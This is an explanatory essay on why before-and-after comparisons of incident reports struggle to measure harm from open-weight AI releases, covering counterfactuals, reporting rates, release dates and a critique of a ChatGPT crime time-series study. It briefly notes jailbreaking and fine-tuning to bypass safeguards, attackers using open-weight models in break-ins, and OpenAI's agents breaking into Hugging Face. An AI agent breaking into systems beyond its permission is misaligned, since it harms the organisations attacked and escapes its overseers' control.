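# Measuring the Harm Caused by Open-Weight AI Models from Their Release Dates

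## What a before-and-after comparison leaves out

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. The weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model behaves. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (23 July 2024), DeepSeek-R1 (20 January 2025) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (July 2026) are well-known open-weight models. A closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, stays on machines that its developer controls. Users reach it through an app or an API, which lets their software send requests to the model, and the developer can log or refuse requests and ban accounts.

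Each model release has a known date and many organizations keep dated records of incidents, so researchers can compare the number of recorded cases of fraud, hacking and other harm before and after a strong model is published. But any difference combines the effect of the release with changes in what people report and with whatever would have happened anyway.

Publication is also permanent. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". Anyone can copy and redistribute the files indefinitely. Users can also get around the safeguards by jailbreaking the model (getting it to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse) or fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). A developer who later finds a problem can publish a better version but cannot delete the copies people already have, so the useful precautions come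 before release. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3, and the model scored 81.0% on a benchmark in the company's own unverified results, against 90.5% for a similar version without the change.

When a government repeals a law, researchers can check whether the law's apparent effect goes away. They cannot do the same for an open-weight model such as Llama 3.1 405B, because nobody can withdraw it to see whether fraud falls.

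### Two readings of a release date

Some people see harm rise after a release and conclude that the release caused it. The clearest published example concerns a closed service, ChatGPT. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Unintentional Consequences*, fitted a trend to weekly reports of cryptocurrency scams on the site Chainabuse. Reports had been rising by about four a week, then jumped immediately by about 722 a week after ChatGPT's release, which they attributed to ChatGPT. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, drew a looser inference of the same kind about AI in general in October 2026, when its newsletter *AISN #84* said that the increase in reported cyber incidents had "closely tracked" the growth of AI hacking skills. For open weights in particular, the argument has more often been a forecast. For example, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said in April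 2026 that it would be "an actual disaster" if Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos reached criminals or hostile states.

Nathan Lambert quotes that forecast in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) because he had argued the opposite. A few weeks earlier, he had written that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, matched Mythos in the relevant abilities, and that its weights had been public for over a month with "little public evidence that much has changed". He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had been released by accident.

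A run of critical flaws and reported break-ins, called "Black October", followed. It included two serious holes in PHP, a programming language that a large share of websites depend on. On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it.

We can learn little about GLM-5.3 from either the quiet month or the loud one. In *The Hackening*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recounts that several groups found the PHP flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model. The quiet month seemed quiet partly because attacks that had already happened were not yet widely known when Lambert looked around and saw little harm. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026), dated 12 November, covers an investigation by Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 traced 25 hacking operations in August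 and September to attackers using other open-weight models (GLM 5.2 and two versions of DeepSeek V4), who got into or took data from 10 organisations.

In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages, from smaller to larger versions. When it published the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, it reported that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far" but added that it could not be aware of all threats. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had already shown that extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, a rate the company judged too low to rely on alone. Its remark is therefore best read as a report of the misuse it had noticed, which may be less than the misuse that occurred.

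Özcan and colleagues accept that nobody has yet witnessed widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but say that this absence "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". I think it can still be informative. If a dangerous release would very probably have caused visible harm within a month, then a month without any counts against the release being dangerous. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely we were to see harm from a dangerous release, which is a question of statistical power.

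The worst harms are very unlikely to occur in the few years a before-and-after comparison covers. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, estimates that open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help with bioweapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. Dividing that by the 30 million deaths he attributes to COVID gives an added chance of about 1 in 300 a year (Greenblatt writes "somewhat more than 0.1%"). Even if he were exactly right, five years would pass without a pandemic caused this way about 98% of the time. He calls his figures rough guesses, but the arithmetic would be similar for any harm that is rare and enormous.

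A quiet period after a release sometimes doesn't help settle the disagreement between supporters and critics of open release. Mowshowitz criticised both Meta's safety testing and its case for open release, but he wrote of Llama 3.1 405B in *Llama Llama-3-405B?* that he did not "predict anything especially bad will happen here". He thought the model was too weak to be very dangerous, and worried more about what it might enable later. The calm after July 2024 therefore doesn't count against critics like him, because he expected it.

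### Waiting for evidence

US policy has relied on evidence arriving in time. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, recommended in *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being. NTIA thought that quantifying their marginal risks and benefits was "extremely difficult", and proposed "leading indicators" that might give warning. One was the ability of the best closed models, since open models would probably match it within months or years.

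President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, which framed NTIA's inquiry, in January 2025, but official testing has continued. On 23 July 2026 the US standards agency NIST published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint effort by the US and UK governments' AI testing bodies. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of developing working exploits for known browser flaws, against 76.2% for the leading US models and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. It also completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Tests like these are the kind of indicator NTIA had in mind. They measure what a model can do, but readers still have to guess how many people will use it to do harm.

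The political debate has meanwhile made little reference to measured harm. The day after the Kimi K3 assessment, 32 technology companies and industry bodies asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), their statement conceded "real and distinct risks", including that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. The Trump administration was then considering sanctions on Chinese makers of open models, but AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports that the reason was alleged theft of US technology.

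Scott Alexander argues for waiting in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He expects criminals to use open-weight models for hacking and governments to ban such models after the first serious damage, and he thinks campaigning for a ban beforehand would waste political capital. He also gives the strongest objection, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attempt between the arrival of a model that doubles an attacker's effectiveness and one that multiplies it a thousandfold.

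His plan also depends on someone being able to tell that an open-weight model contributed to the damage, a requirement he does not discuss. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the general problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting may leave society exposed. On scams, fraud and similar misuse, the report cites many documented cases but little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

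### The counterfactual

Claiming that a release caused harm means comparing what happened with what would have happened if the developer had kept the weights private. Nobody can observe this second scenario, called the counterfactual, so every estimate of a release's effect includes an estimate of it, even if nobody states it. The weeks before the release are a common stand-in, but a poor one if anything else was changing.

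Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths is relative to a world where nobody releases such models with open weights and where closed models have high-quality safeguards against helping with bioweapons. The second condition matters a great deal, because if closed models in that world were easy to jailbreak, some of the same attackers would get the same help from them, and fewer deaths would be attributable to open weights.

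Confirming that attackers used open-weight models does not measure how much harm those models added. In the break-ins that Unit 42 investigated, the attackers ran open-weight models and 10 organisations suffered. Without those models, the same people might have used a closed model under false pretences, or worked by hand and reached fewer targets. Unit 42 thinks that AI raised the volume of attacks and left their complexity unchanged, which suggests that there would have been fewer victims without the open-weight models, though not zero. The marginal effect of these models is the harm beyond what closed models and older tools would have allowed, which here is 10 victims minus the unknown number there would have been without them.

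Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who blogs as antirez, argues that open releases add little harm, because open models appear after similarly capable models have been available through an API for some time. He may be right about many releases, but he offers no measurement, and one would be hard to find. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a theoretical model of release decisions, lists six unmeasured quantities, including the harm from attackers whom only a public release enables. No published study with a comparison group appears to have estimated the harm from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi K3.

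### Three factors in one ratio

A little algebra shows what a before-and-after comparison contains. Take two periods of equal length, one on each side of the release. Let H₀ be the number of real incidents before and H₁ the number after. Let p₀ and p₁ be the reporting rates, meaning the share of real incidents that someone detects, reports and labels as involving AI. The number of reports in each period is then R₀ = p₀H₀ and R₁ = p₁H₁. Finally, let C be the counterfactual: the number of real incidents that the second period would have seen without the release. Then

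**R₁ / R₀ = (p₁ / p₀) × (H₁ / C) × (C / H₀)**

The ratio of reported incidents after the release to those before it equals the change in the reporting rate, times the effect of the release, times the change that would have happened anyway. C, the number of incidents that would have happened after the release date without the release, cancels out on the right-hand side. The equation therefore holds for any value of C, so we can't determine C from the reports alone.

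Suppose reported incidents rise by 50% after a release, from 200 to 300. Say there were 1,000 real incidents before the release, and 20% of them were reported. Without the release, there would have been 1,190 in the second period, perhaps because closed models were improving at the same time. The release raised that by 5%, to about 1,250. Press attention also raised the reporting rate to 24%, which brought the number of reports to 300. Together, the three changes produce the 50% rise (1.19 × 1.05 × 1.20 ≈ 1.50). If the developer had withheld the weights and the reporting rate had still risen to 24%, there would have been about 286 reports, so the release accounts for about 14 of the 100 extra reports.

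Other combinations fit the same records. All the numbers below are invented, and every row starts from 1,000 real incidents and 200 reports.

| Reports after | Reporting rate after | Real incidents without the release | Real incidents with it | Difference made by the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20% | 1,000 | 1,500 | +500 |
| 300 | 24% | 1,190 | 1,250 | +60 |
| 300 | 28% | 1,300 | 1,071 | −229 |
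| 200 | 16% | 1,000 | 1,250 | +250 |
| 200 | 20% | 800 | 1,000 | +200 |

The top row attributes the whole rise to the release, which is correct only if reporting stayed the same and nothing else would have changed. In the third row the release *reduced* harm, which is possible in principle because defenders use open-weight models too. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked some of Hugging Face's forensic work, and the company turned to open-weight models.

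The last two rows both show 200 reports before the release and 200 after, although in each the release raised real incidents by a quarter. In the bottom row, harm would otherwise have fallen by a fifth, perhaps because of better defences, and the release cancelled that improvement. In the row above it, the reporting rate fell, for a reason peculiar to open weights. CBS News notes that Anthropic could ban and report accounts that misused Claude because it runs the model itself. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the makers of open-weight models cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse back to its source. If a release draws offenders away from closed models, some of their activity drops out of the records, and the release itself lowers the reporting rate.

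Luu and Samuel's fitted trend accounts for part of the third factor in the identity, because it projects the earlier rise of four reports a week forward and measures the jump from that projection. It doesn't account for a change in the reporting rate or for any other cause of scams that arrived around the same time as ChatGPT.

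## Choosing the effect and the date

Before estimating the counterfactual C, an analyst has to decide what "without the release" means. It could mean a world where no model had that ability, where only closed models had it, where similar weights came out a few months later, or where no developer published the weights of strong models. C differs between these worlds, and so does the effect of the release.

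Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer publishes the weights of a model more capable than any earlier open-weight model, and there are then 1,060 incidents a month. There would be 1,040 if only closed models had the same ability, and 1,000 if no model had it. Older, weaker open-weight models account for 30 of the monthly incidents in all three cases. Another developer would have published comparable weights six months later.

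| Effect | Comparison world | Size in the example | Decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model exists at all | Nobody has a model of this ability | +60 a month | Whether to build or offer it in any form |
| Its weights are open (the marginal effect) | Only closed models have this ability | +20 a month | Whether to publish weights or sell access through an API |
| Its weights arrive earlier | Comparable weights come out six months later | +120 in total | When to publish |
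| Open-weight models exist as a class | Nobody publishes the weights of any strong model | +50 a month | Whether to restrict open weights in general |

Evaluating a policy on release timing, such as a rule that developers wait six months before publishing weights, requires estimating the effect of a model arriving earlier. In the example, this effect is the monthly marginal effect times the head start (20 × 6 = 120), and it stops growing once the other developer catches up. A delay could prevent more harm than that if defenders use the extra months to protect themselves, for example by fixing software flaws that closed models have helped them find.

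Llama 3.1 405B may have had a head start of one day over a comparable open-weight model. Willison (2024) noted that the French company Mistral released Mistral Large 2, a second open-weight model in the class of OpenAI's GPT-4, on 24 July 2024, the day after Meta released 405B. Mistral's licence allowed only research and non-commercial use, which would not stop a criminal, and in the company's own tests the model beat 405B at code and mathematics. If Meta had kept 405B private, people would have had weights of similar ability a day later, unless Mistral published only because Meta did. A rise in harm after July 2024 could therefore be evidence about the effect of GPT-4-class open weights but little evidence about the effect of Meta's decision.

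People who disagree about open weights are often answering different questions. Greenblatt's estimate of deaths from bioweapons is about open-weight models as a class, while Sanfilippo's argument that open releases add little harm is about the marginal effect of a release. A single release can add very little harm even when the class adds a lot, because another open-weight model would soon have taken its place.

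### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a framework for the marginal question in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Their "marginal risk" corresponds to the marginal effect, but they also allow other reference points, including hypothetical ones. If the reference point is an API-only release, the analyst has to check how well the API's safeguards work rather than assume that a closed release is safe.

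The framework has six steps, which are easiest to follow with an example. Take spear phishing, meaning fraudulent messages tailored to one victim. The analyst

1. describes the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources
2. establishes how much spear phishing happens without open models
3. examines existing defences, such as email filters that catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them
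4. looks for evidence that open models add risk beyond this
5. considers how easily defenders could adapt
6. states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues then assessed seven studies of misuse, one each on spear phishing, cybersecurity, disinformation, biosecurity, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. They judged the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies are not necessarily flawed, they add, but none is enough on its own to show that open models increased the risk to society. They also think this explains some of the disagreement over open models, because researchers compared conclusions after covering different steps under different assumptions.

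In preliminary assessments, they judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software vulnerabilities to be low, because attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the same models, and a closed developer would struggle to tell a criminal's search from a security researcher's. They judged the marginal risk of sexual images altered to show real people to be considerable, because people can fine-tune open image models to depict a specific person, run them on a laptop or phone, and ignore the restrictions a closed developer would enforce. Several documented incidents supported this second judgment.

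The cybersecurity judgement dates from February 2024, when the group knew of no case of malicious users successfully automating vulnerability detection with open models. Attackers have since used open-weight models in the break-ins that Unit 42 traced. This weakens the reason for the low estimate, but nobody has yet replaced that estimate with a number.

The framework is a checklist, with no method for turning incident counts into a marginal effect. A before-and-after comparison is one way to attempt step 4, but only if the analyst has settled the baseline in steps 2 and 3. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not weigh the benefits of release against the risks and does not cover risks nobody has thought of.

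### Candidate dates

The choice of effect narrows the choice of date. The natural date for measuring the marginal effect is the day people could first download the weights, while the effect of the model existing at all is better measured from the day they could first use it in any form. Public attention may peak on a different day from either of these.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi K3 |
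|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 23 July 2024 | 20 January 2025 | 16 July 2026, with access through an API |
| Leak | Probably 22 July 2024 | None known | None known |
| Publication of weights | 23 July 2024 | 20 January 2025 | 27 July 2026 |
| Smaller or modified versions | 8B, 70B and a compressed 405B on the same day; volunteers' compressed versions afterwards | Six smaller models trained on R1's output, on the same day | K3.1 Pro, the later successor with filtered training data |
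| Peak of public attention | Not established | 27–28 January 2025 | Probably 16–17 July 2026, going by share prices |

The 405B weights probably leaked about a day early. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, a newsletter from release day, reported that a copy of almost 820 GB had appeared on Hugging Face before the launch. The investment site LongPort carried a report that people could already download the model, and NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta's Newest LLM* placed the leak on the message board 4chan. These accounts are second-hand and may share a source, but the reported size is consistent with 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 GB at two bytes each.

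A one-day difference in the release date does not affect a study that counts incidents by week or month, but it could matter in a daily series. The fact that the release was expected could matter too, because journalists and security firms could start looking for misuse on the first morning. The Decoder's *Meta launches largest Llama model complete with weights* had reported an employee's statement that the model would come out on 23 July, the date also given in the licence on Meta's *Llama-3.1-405B* (2024) download page.

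A leak can matter much more when the developer never meant to publish the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and according to *Runaway LLaMA* the model appeared on 4chan a week later. The date of the leak is therefore the relevant one for measuring the effect of open weights.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, 11 days after launching the model. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that Moonshot offered the model through its API at launch and promised the weights by 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026) page on Hugging Face counted down to that date. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recorded the release on the 27th, and Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, confirmed it the next day. The joint US and UK assessment and the technology companies'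 statement on open weights both appeared before anyone could download the model.

The delay is useful in principle, because any extra harm between 16 and 27 July must come from something other than K3's open weights. But 11 days is too short for most incident records. Demand also exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity, so within days the company stopped taking new subscriptions, and some people who wanted the model couldn't get it.

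The release of K3's weights on 27 July also changed less for many users than it might seem. Willison found seven companies already offering K3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to whichever company hosts a model, and most charged the same as Moonshot. For people content to use a hosted model, the release mainly removed Moonshot's queue and oversight. People who wanted to fine-tune K3 or run it unobserved gained more, if they had machines that could hold 1.56 TB of weights.

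### When attention and release come apart

The public reaction to DeepSeek-R1 came a week after its release in January 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares share prices around the releases of R1 and Kimi K3. The paper measures the reaction to R1 from the close of trading on 24 January to the close on 27 January, because prices hardly responded until adoption data and outside analyses had circulated. For K3, it uses a window from 15 to 17 July 2026 because investors reacted almost at once.

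The S&P 500 fell 1.5% in both windows. The chipmaker Nvidia lost 17.0% in the first and 4.6% in the second, while the Chinese developer Zhipu lost 35.1% in the second. Taboga does not treat any of these falls as the effect of a release. Both windows overlapped with company earnings reports, and the second also included a wider fall in semiconductor shares and a renewed escalation of the war between the US and Iran. Other news might have pushed prices up as well as down, so he says the declines cannot generally serve even as upper bounds on the releases' effects.

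Share prices are close to the best data for a study like this. Markets record them continuously, none go unreported, and thousands of people are paid to react quickly. If an economist can't isolate a release's effect on them over three days, a researcher who compares monthly fraud reports should expect more trouble. Taboga also follows market commentary in setting the windows and calls their boundaries "somewhat arbitrary". Commentators settled on 24–27 January because prices moved then, so the window describes the reaction well but is a poor test of whether there was one.

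Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026) chose nearly the same date using different evidence. For *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, they collected posts mentioning DeepSeek from 17 groups of users on the social network Bluesky, ranging from AI researchers to marine biologists. Their model, adapted from epidemic models, separates direct reactions to news from interest that spreads between users who follow each other. They set the start of the event at 27 January, when Nvidia's shares fell sharply and DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store. They based the date on these outside events rather than on their own series of posts, which is the safer practice.

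In 10 of the 11 groups with enough data for a reliable fit, activity peaked between 1.3 and 1.6 days after the start of 27 January. The groups closest to AI (two AI communities, computer scientists and engineers) also showed a small rise just after 20 January, while most others stayed flat until the 27th. As Huynh and colleagues point out, the model allows a burst of direct reaction only in the 24 hours from 27 January, so it attributes that early rise to users influencing each other. An analysis built on a single date attributes whatever happens outside its chosen window to some other cause.

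The 27th is a sensible date for a study of public conversation, but it has two drawbacks for a study of harm. Press attention can raise the reporting rate, which might explain an entire jump in reported harm on that date. Also, the app that topped the chart ran on DeepSeek's own servers, so its downloads are evidence about a cheap new chatbot rather than open weights.

Choosing the wrong date also makes a real effect look smaller. Suppose a release adds five incidents a day once offenders start using it, and an analyst compares the 28 days before and after the chosen date. If offenders began on 27 January and the analyst picks the 20th, a quarter of the days after the chosen date contain no effect, and the estimate drops to 3.75. If offenders began on the 20th and the analyst picks the 27th, the estimate is again 3.75, because a week of extra incidents has raised the baseline. For K3, if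 the effect began when the weights were released but the analyst used the launch date, the estimate would be about 3.0.

Trying several dates and reporting the most striking result makes a false alarm more likely. Five independent tests at the usual 5% significance level have about a 23% chance of producing at least one. Tests on neighbouring dates share most of their data, so their combined chance is lower, but still above 5%. Before looking at the outcome, an analyst estimating the marginal effect should choose the day the weights became available (20 January for R1 and 27 July for K3) as the main date, and report results for the other dates beside it.

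### Why harm is unlikely to jump on the day

Even with the right date, an abrupt break would be surprising, because people need suitable hardware to run a model's weights, whereas they can use a website like ChatGPT the day it opens. According to Meta's notes, reposted on a forum as *Meta has released and open-sourced Llama 3.1 in three different sizes*, the 405B model needs about 750 GB of disk space and two server nodes. Meta also published a version compressed to 8 bits per parameter, and Willison noted in *Introducing Llama 3.1* that it needs only one node. He expected the 8B model to run comfortably on consumer hardware, and had already run a 70B model on a laptop with 64 GB of memory.

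The versions most people can run on the day of release are the weaker ones. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Llama 3.1 models*, volunteers planned to compress the 8-billion-parameter version first, then the 70-billion and finally the 405-billion. After LLaMA leaked in 2023, other people had to do work to fit the 65-billion-parameter version onto a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, and the 13-billion one onto a MacBook.

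Offenders also have to hear about the model, find out what it's good for and build tools around it. Renting access from a host means they don't need their own hardware, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that dedicated hosts know which models their customers are using and could help developers monitor them. Someone who picked open weights to avoid being watched may prefer to run the model themselves, even though that takes longer.

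The hacking operations that Unit 42 investigated give a rough idea of the delay. Some of the attackers used GLM-5.2, which was released about a month before K3 launched in mid-July. The operations took place in August and September, roughly six weeks to three and a half months after GLM-5.2's release. This is one investigation, and attackers may have experimented with GLM-5.2 earlier without anyone noticing.

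Ordinary users were even slower to switch. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64% of the text passing through OpenRouter in the week that R1, the best-known open-weight release, came out, and still 62% a year later. By the week of 20 July 2026, just before K3's weights appeared, their share had fallen to 23%. The remainder includes some closed models from other companies, and OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers with no criminal purpose, so the figures can't show when offenders switched.

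Slow uptake is a problem for the usual statistical test. An interrupted time series fits a trend to the period before a date and tests for a change afterwards:

**Yₜ = α + βt + γDₜ + δ(t − t₀)Dₜ + εₜ**

Here Yₜ is the number of reports in week t, t₀ is the release date, and Dₜ is 0 before the release and 1 after it. α is the starting level, β is the weekly trend before the release, and εₜ is random variation. The effect of the release can appear as γ, an immediate jump, or as δ, a change in slope. In Luu and Samuel's study of scam reports, β is the weekly rise before the release and γ is the jump.

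Suppose a series has a flat average of 100 reports a week, and a release eventually adds 20 a week. Offenders could adopt the model at once or steadily over 26 weeks. If reports arrive independently, a weekly count around 100 has a standard deviation of about 10, and averaging over more weeks reduces this variation.

| Weeks after release | Average extra reports, immediate uptake | Average extra reports, gradual uptake | Random variation in the average |
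|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 1.5 | ±5.0 |
| 13 | 20 | 5.0 | ±2.8 |
| 26 | 20 | 10 | ±2.0 |

After four weeks, an immediate effect is four times the random variation, while a gradual one is less than a third of it and practically undetectable, even though both releases eventually do the same damage. In the gradual version, the true γ is zero and δ is about 0.8 reports a week, so an analyst who tests only for a jump will correctly find none and may wrongly conclude that the release was harmless. Real data would be harder to interpret because the analyst also has to estimate the earlier trend, and because scams and hacking campaigns tend to come in clusters.

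Waiting 26 weeks solves the statistical problem in the table but makes it harder to attribute a change to the release. A sudden jump on a given day is persuasive because few other causes would start that day. A gradual change over six months could equally come from improving closed models, a new type of scam, or the next open-weight release. An analyst who expects gradual uptake should therefore state in advance how long it should take, based on evidence such as the lag in the Unit 42 cases, and test for a change in slope as well as a jump.

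## What existing before-and-after claims rest on

Luu and Samuel tested for both a jump and a change of slope after the release of ChatGPT. Their study appears to be the fullest interrupted time series on AI and crime, and they believe it is the first to back warnings about AI-assisted crime with statistical tests. ChatGPT is a closed service, so their results are not evidence about open weights. But an interrupted time series measuring the harm from DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi K3 would run into many of the same problems.

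Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, fitted the equation from the previous section to weekly counts of reports, with 30 November 2022 as the release date t₀. The counterfactual is the old line, α + βt, extended past that date. The estimated effect in any later week is the gap between the new line and the extended one, γ + δ(t − t₀), which is the jump plus the accumulated change in trend. The method doesn't need a comparison group, so it is useful when an event reaches everyone at once, but it assumes that reports would have kept to the old line without the release.

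Luu and Samuel took their counts from two websites. On AbuseIPDB, system administrators report the IP addresses (numbers that identify machines on the internet) behind attacks on their systems. The AbuseIPDB dataset has 464,190,074 reports from 1 January 2022 to 29 October 2023, about 48 weeks on each side of ChatGPT's release. The second dataset, from Chainabuse, has 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams from 1 January 2021 to 10 October 2023.

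### A jump that mostly fades

Before the release, weekly AbuseIPDB reports were rising by 14,110 each week. They then jumped by 1,120,000, and the weekly trend fell by 16,670. Luu and Samuel call this fall "trivial" beside the jump, but it accumulates. After 48 weeks, it lowers weekly reports by about 800,000, which offsets about 70% of the jump.

The table works out the gap between the two lines at the start and end of the period after the release.

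| | Old trend extended (reports a week) | Gap | Gap as a share of the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseIPDB, at the release | 4,608,000 | 1,120,000 | 24% |
| AbuseIPDB, 48 weeks later | 5,286,000 | 320,000 | 6% |
| Chainabuse, at the release | 950 | 722 | 76% |
| Chainabuse, 45 weeks later | 1,140 | 1,180 | 104% |

On average, AbuseIPDB reports were about 15% above the old trend during those 48 weeks. If the gap had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have closed around March 2024. A real effect of ChatGPT could fade like this, and Luu and Samuel suggest that people became more alert to AI-driven scams and that security systems improved. But a temporary disturbance unrelated to AI, such as one large wave of automated attacks, would fade the same way.

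On Chainabuse the gap grew instead. The weekly trend rose by about 10 reports after the release, and by October 2023 the fitted number of scam reports was about twice what the old trend projected. Luu and Samuel argue that both datasets support the same hypothesis and attribute the different shapes to the type of crime. Both series jump at the same date, but any other event in late 2022 that affected both sites would also produce that agreement.

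The slopes are much less certain than the jumps. For AbuseIPDB, the change in trend has a p-value of 0.079, meaning that if the release had not affected the trend, random variation would produce a change at least this large about 8% of the time. The trend before the release is also uncertain (p = 0.057), with a 95% interval from a weekly fall of about 450 reports to a weekly rise of 28,700. The counterfactual extends that trend for another 48 weeks, so a small change in its slope moves the far end a long way. Because the fitted line always passes through the midpoint of the earlier weeks, moving its slope from one end of the interval to the other changes the final gap from about 1.4 million reports a week above the old trend to about 0.7 million below it.

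### What the corrections fix

Even those intervals are too narrow, because ordinary regression treats each week's random variation as unrelated to the week before. Bad weeks for scams tend to follow other bad weeks, so each extra week adds less information than an independent one would.

Luu and Samuel dealt with this by refitting both series with ARIMA models, which allow part of one week's deviation from the line to carry over into the next. They estimated that about 60% carries over in the AbuseIPDB data and 65% in the Chainabuse data. With 60% carry-over, an average over 95 weeks is about as precise as one over 24 independent weeks.

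| | Ordinary regression (95% interval) | ARIMA (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AbuseIPDB, jump | 1,120,000 (625,000 to 1,610,000) | 1,120,000 (518,000 to 1,720,000) |
| AbuseIPDB, change in weekly trend | −16,670 (−35,300 to 1,960) | −16,670 (−56,600 to 23,200) |
| Chainabuse, jump | 722 (416 to 1,028) | 700 (58 to 1,342) |
| Chainabuse, change in weekly trend | +10.2 (0.3 to 20.1) | +13.6 (−10.2 to 37.4) |

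Both jumps remain statistically significant in the other model, which is a point in the study's favour. The changes in trend do not, with p-values of 0.404 for AbuseIPDB and 0.263 for Chainabuse. The "sustained increase" in cryptocurrency scams that Luu and Samuel emphasise in their discussion therefore depends on the ordinary regression. The jump in scam reports could be anywhere from 6% to 141% of the projected level. The AbuseIPDB coefficients are worth checking in any replication, because they are identical to every printed digit in the two models, which would be unusual if Luu and Samuel had estimated them separately.

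The ARIMA model for Chainabuse also controls for the price of Bitcoin, since high prices might attract both scammers and victims. The price had little relation to the number of reports (p = 0.529), and controlling for it reduced the jump only from 722 to 700. This makes it less likely that a broader change in the cryptocurrency market explains the jump.

Controlling for the price of Bitcoin does not account for the collapse of FTX, however. This large cryptocurrency exchange filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, 19 days before ChatGPT came out. Its customers lost access to their deposits, which suddenly gave many people a reason to report a loss. It also made them likely targets for fraudsters who offer to recover lost money for a fee. Gomez, van Liebergen and colleagues (2024) found in *Sorting Out the Bad Seeds* that these scams had the highest median loss ($1,700) among cryptocurrency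 scams reported to the Better Business Bureau. The effects of the collapse could have lasted for months regardless of Bitcoin's price. Because the two events were so close together, the regression would attribute to ChatGPT most of any lasting rise that FTX caused.

A comparison series would help here. Luu and Samuel mention that adding one can rule out alternative explanations, but they didn't use one. They also don't report running the model on a date when nothing relevant happened. They warn readers to interpret causality "with caution", because observational data often leave out other causes. ARIMA models better estimate how much reports vary around the line, but they cannot show whether reports would have followed that line without ChatGPT.

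### When Chainabuse opened

Chainabuse did not exist for about half of the period that Luu and Samuel studied. It opened to the public on 18 May 2022 with "hundreds of reports", according to TRM Labs' *TRM Announces Launch of Chainabuse, the Multi-Chain Scam Reporting Tool* (2022). The series starts in January 2021, and the fitted line implies about 49,000 reports before Chainabuse opened.

People cannot have filed those reports on the public site at the time. TRM Labs, which runs Chainabuse, may have imported them from somewhere else, or later users may have entered the dates of old incidents. Either way, the data for about 72 of the 100 weeks before ChatGPT's release come from a different process than the data after it. The site had operated normally for only 28 weeks before the release, and reports to a new website tend to grow as more people hear about it. A trend line fitted mostly to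 the earlier records could easily miss this growth, which would then look like a jump.

The totals don't match either. When an ordinary regression includes a starting level, its fitted values add up to the actual total. The published coefficients give a total of about 163,000 reports, 118,000 fewer than the 281,115 in the dataset. Duplicates or incomplete records might account for the difference, but the gap needs an explanation before anyone relies on the weekly series.

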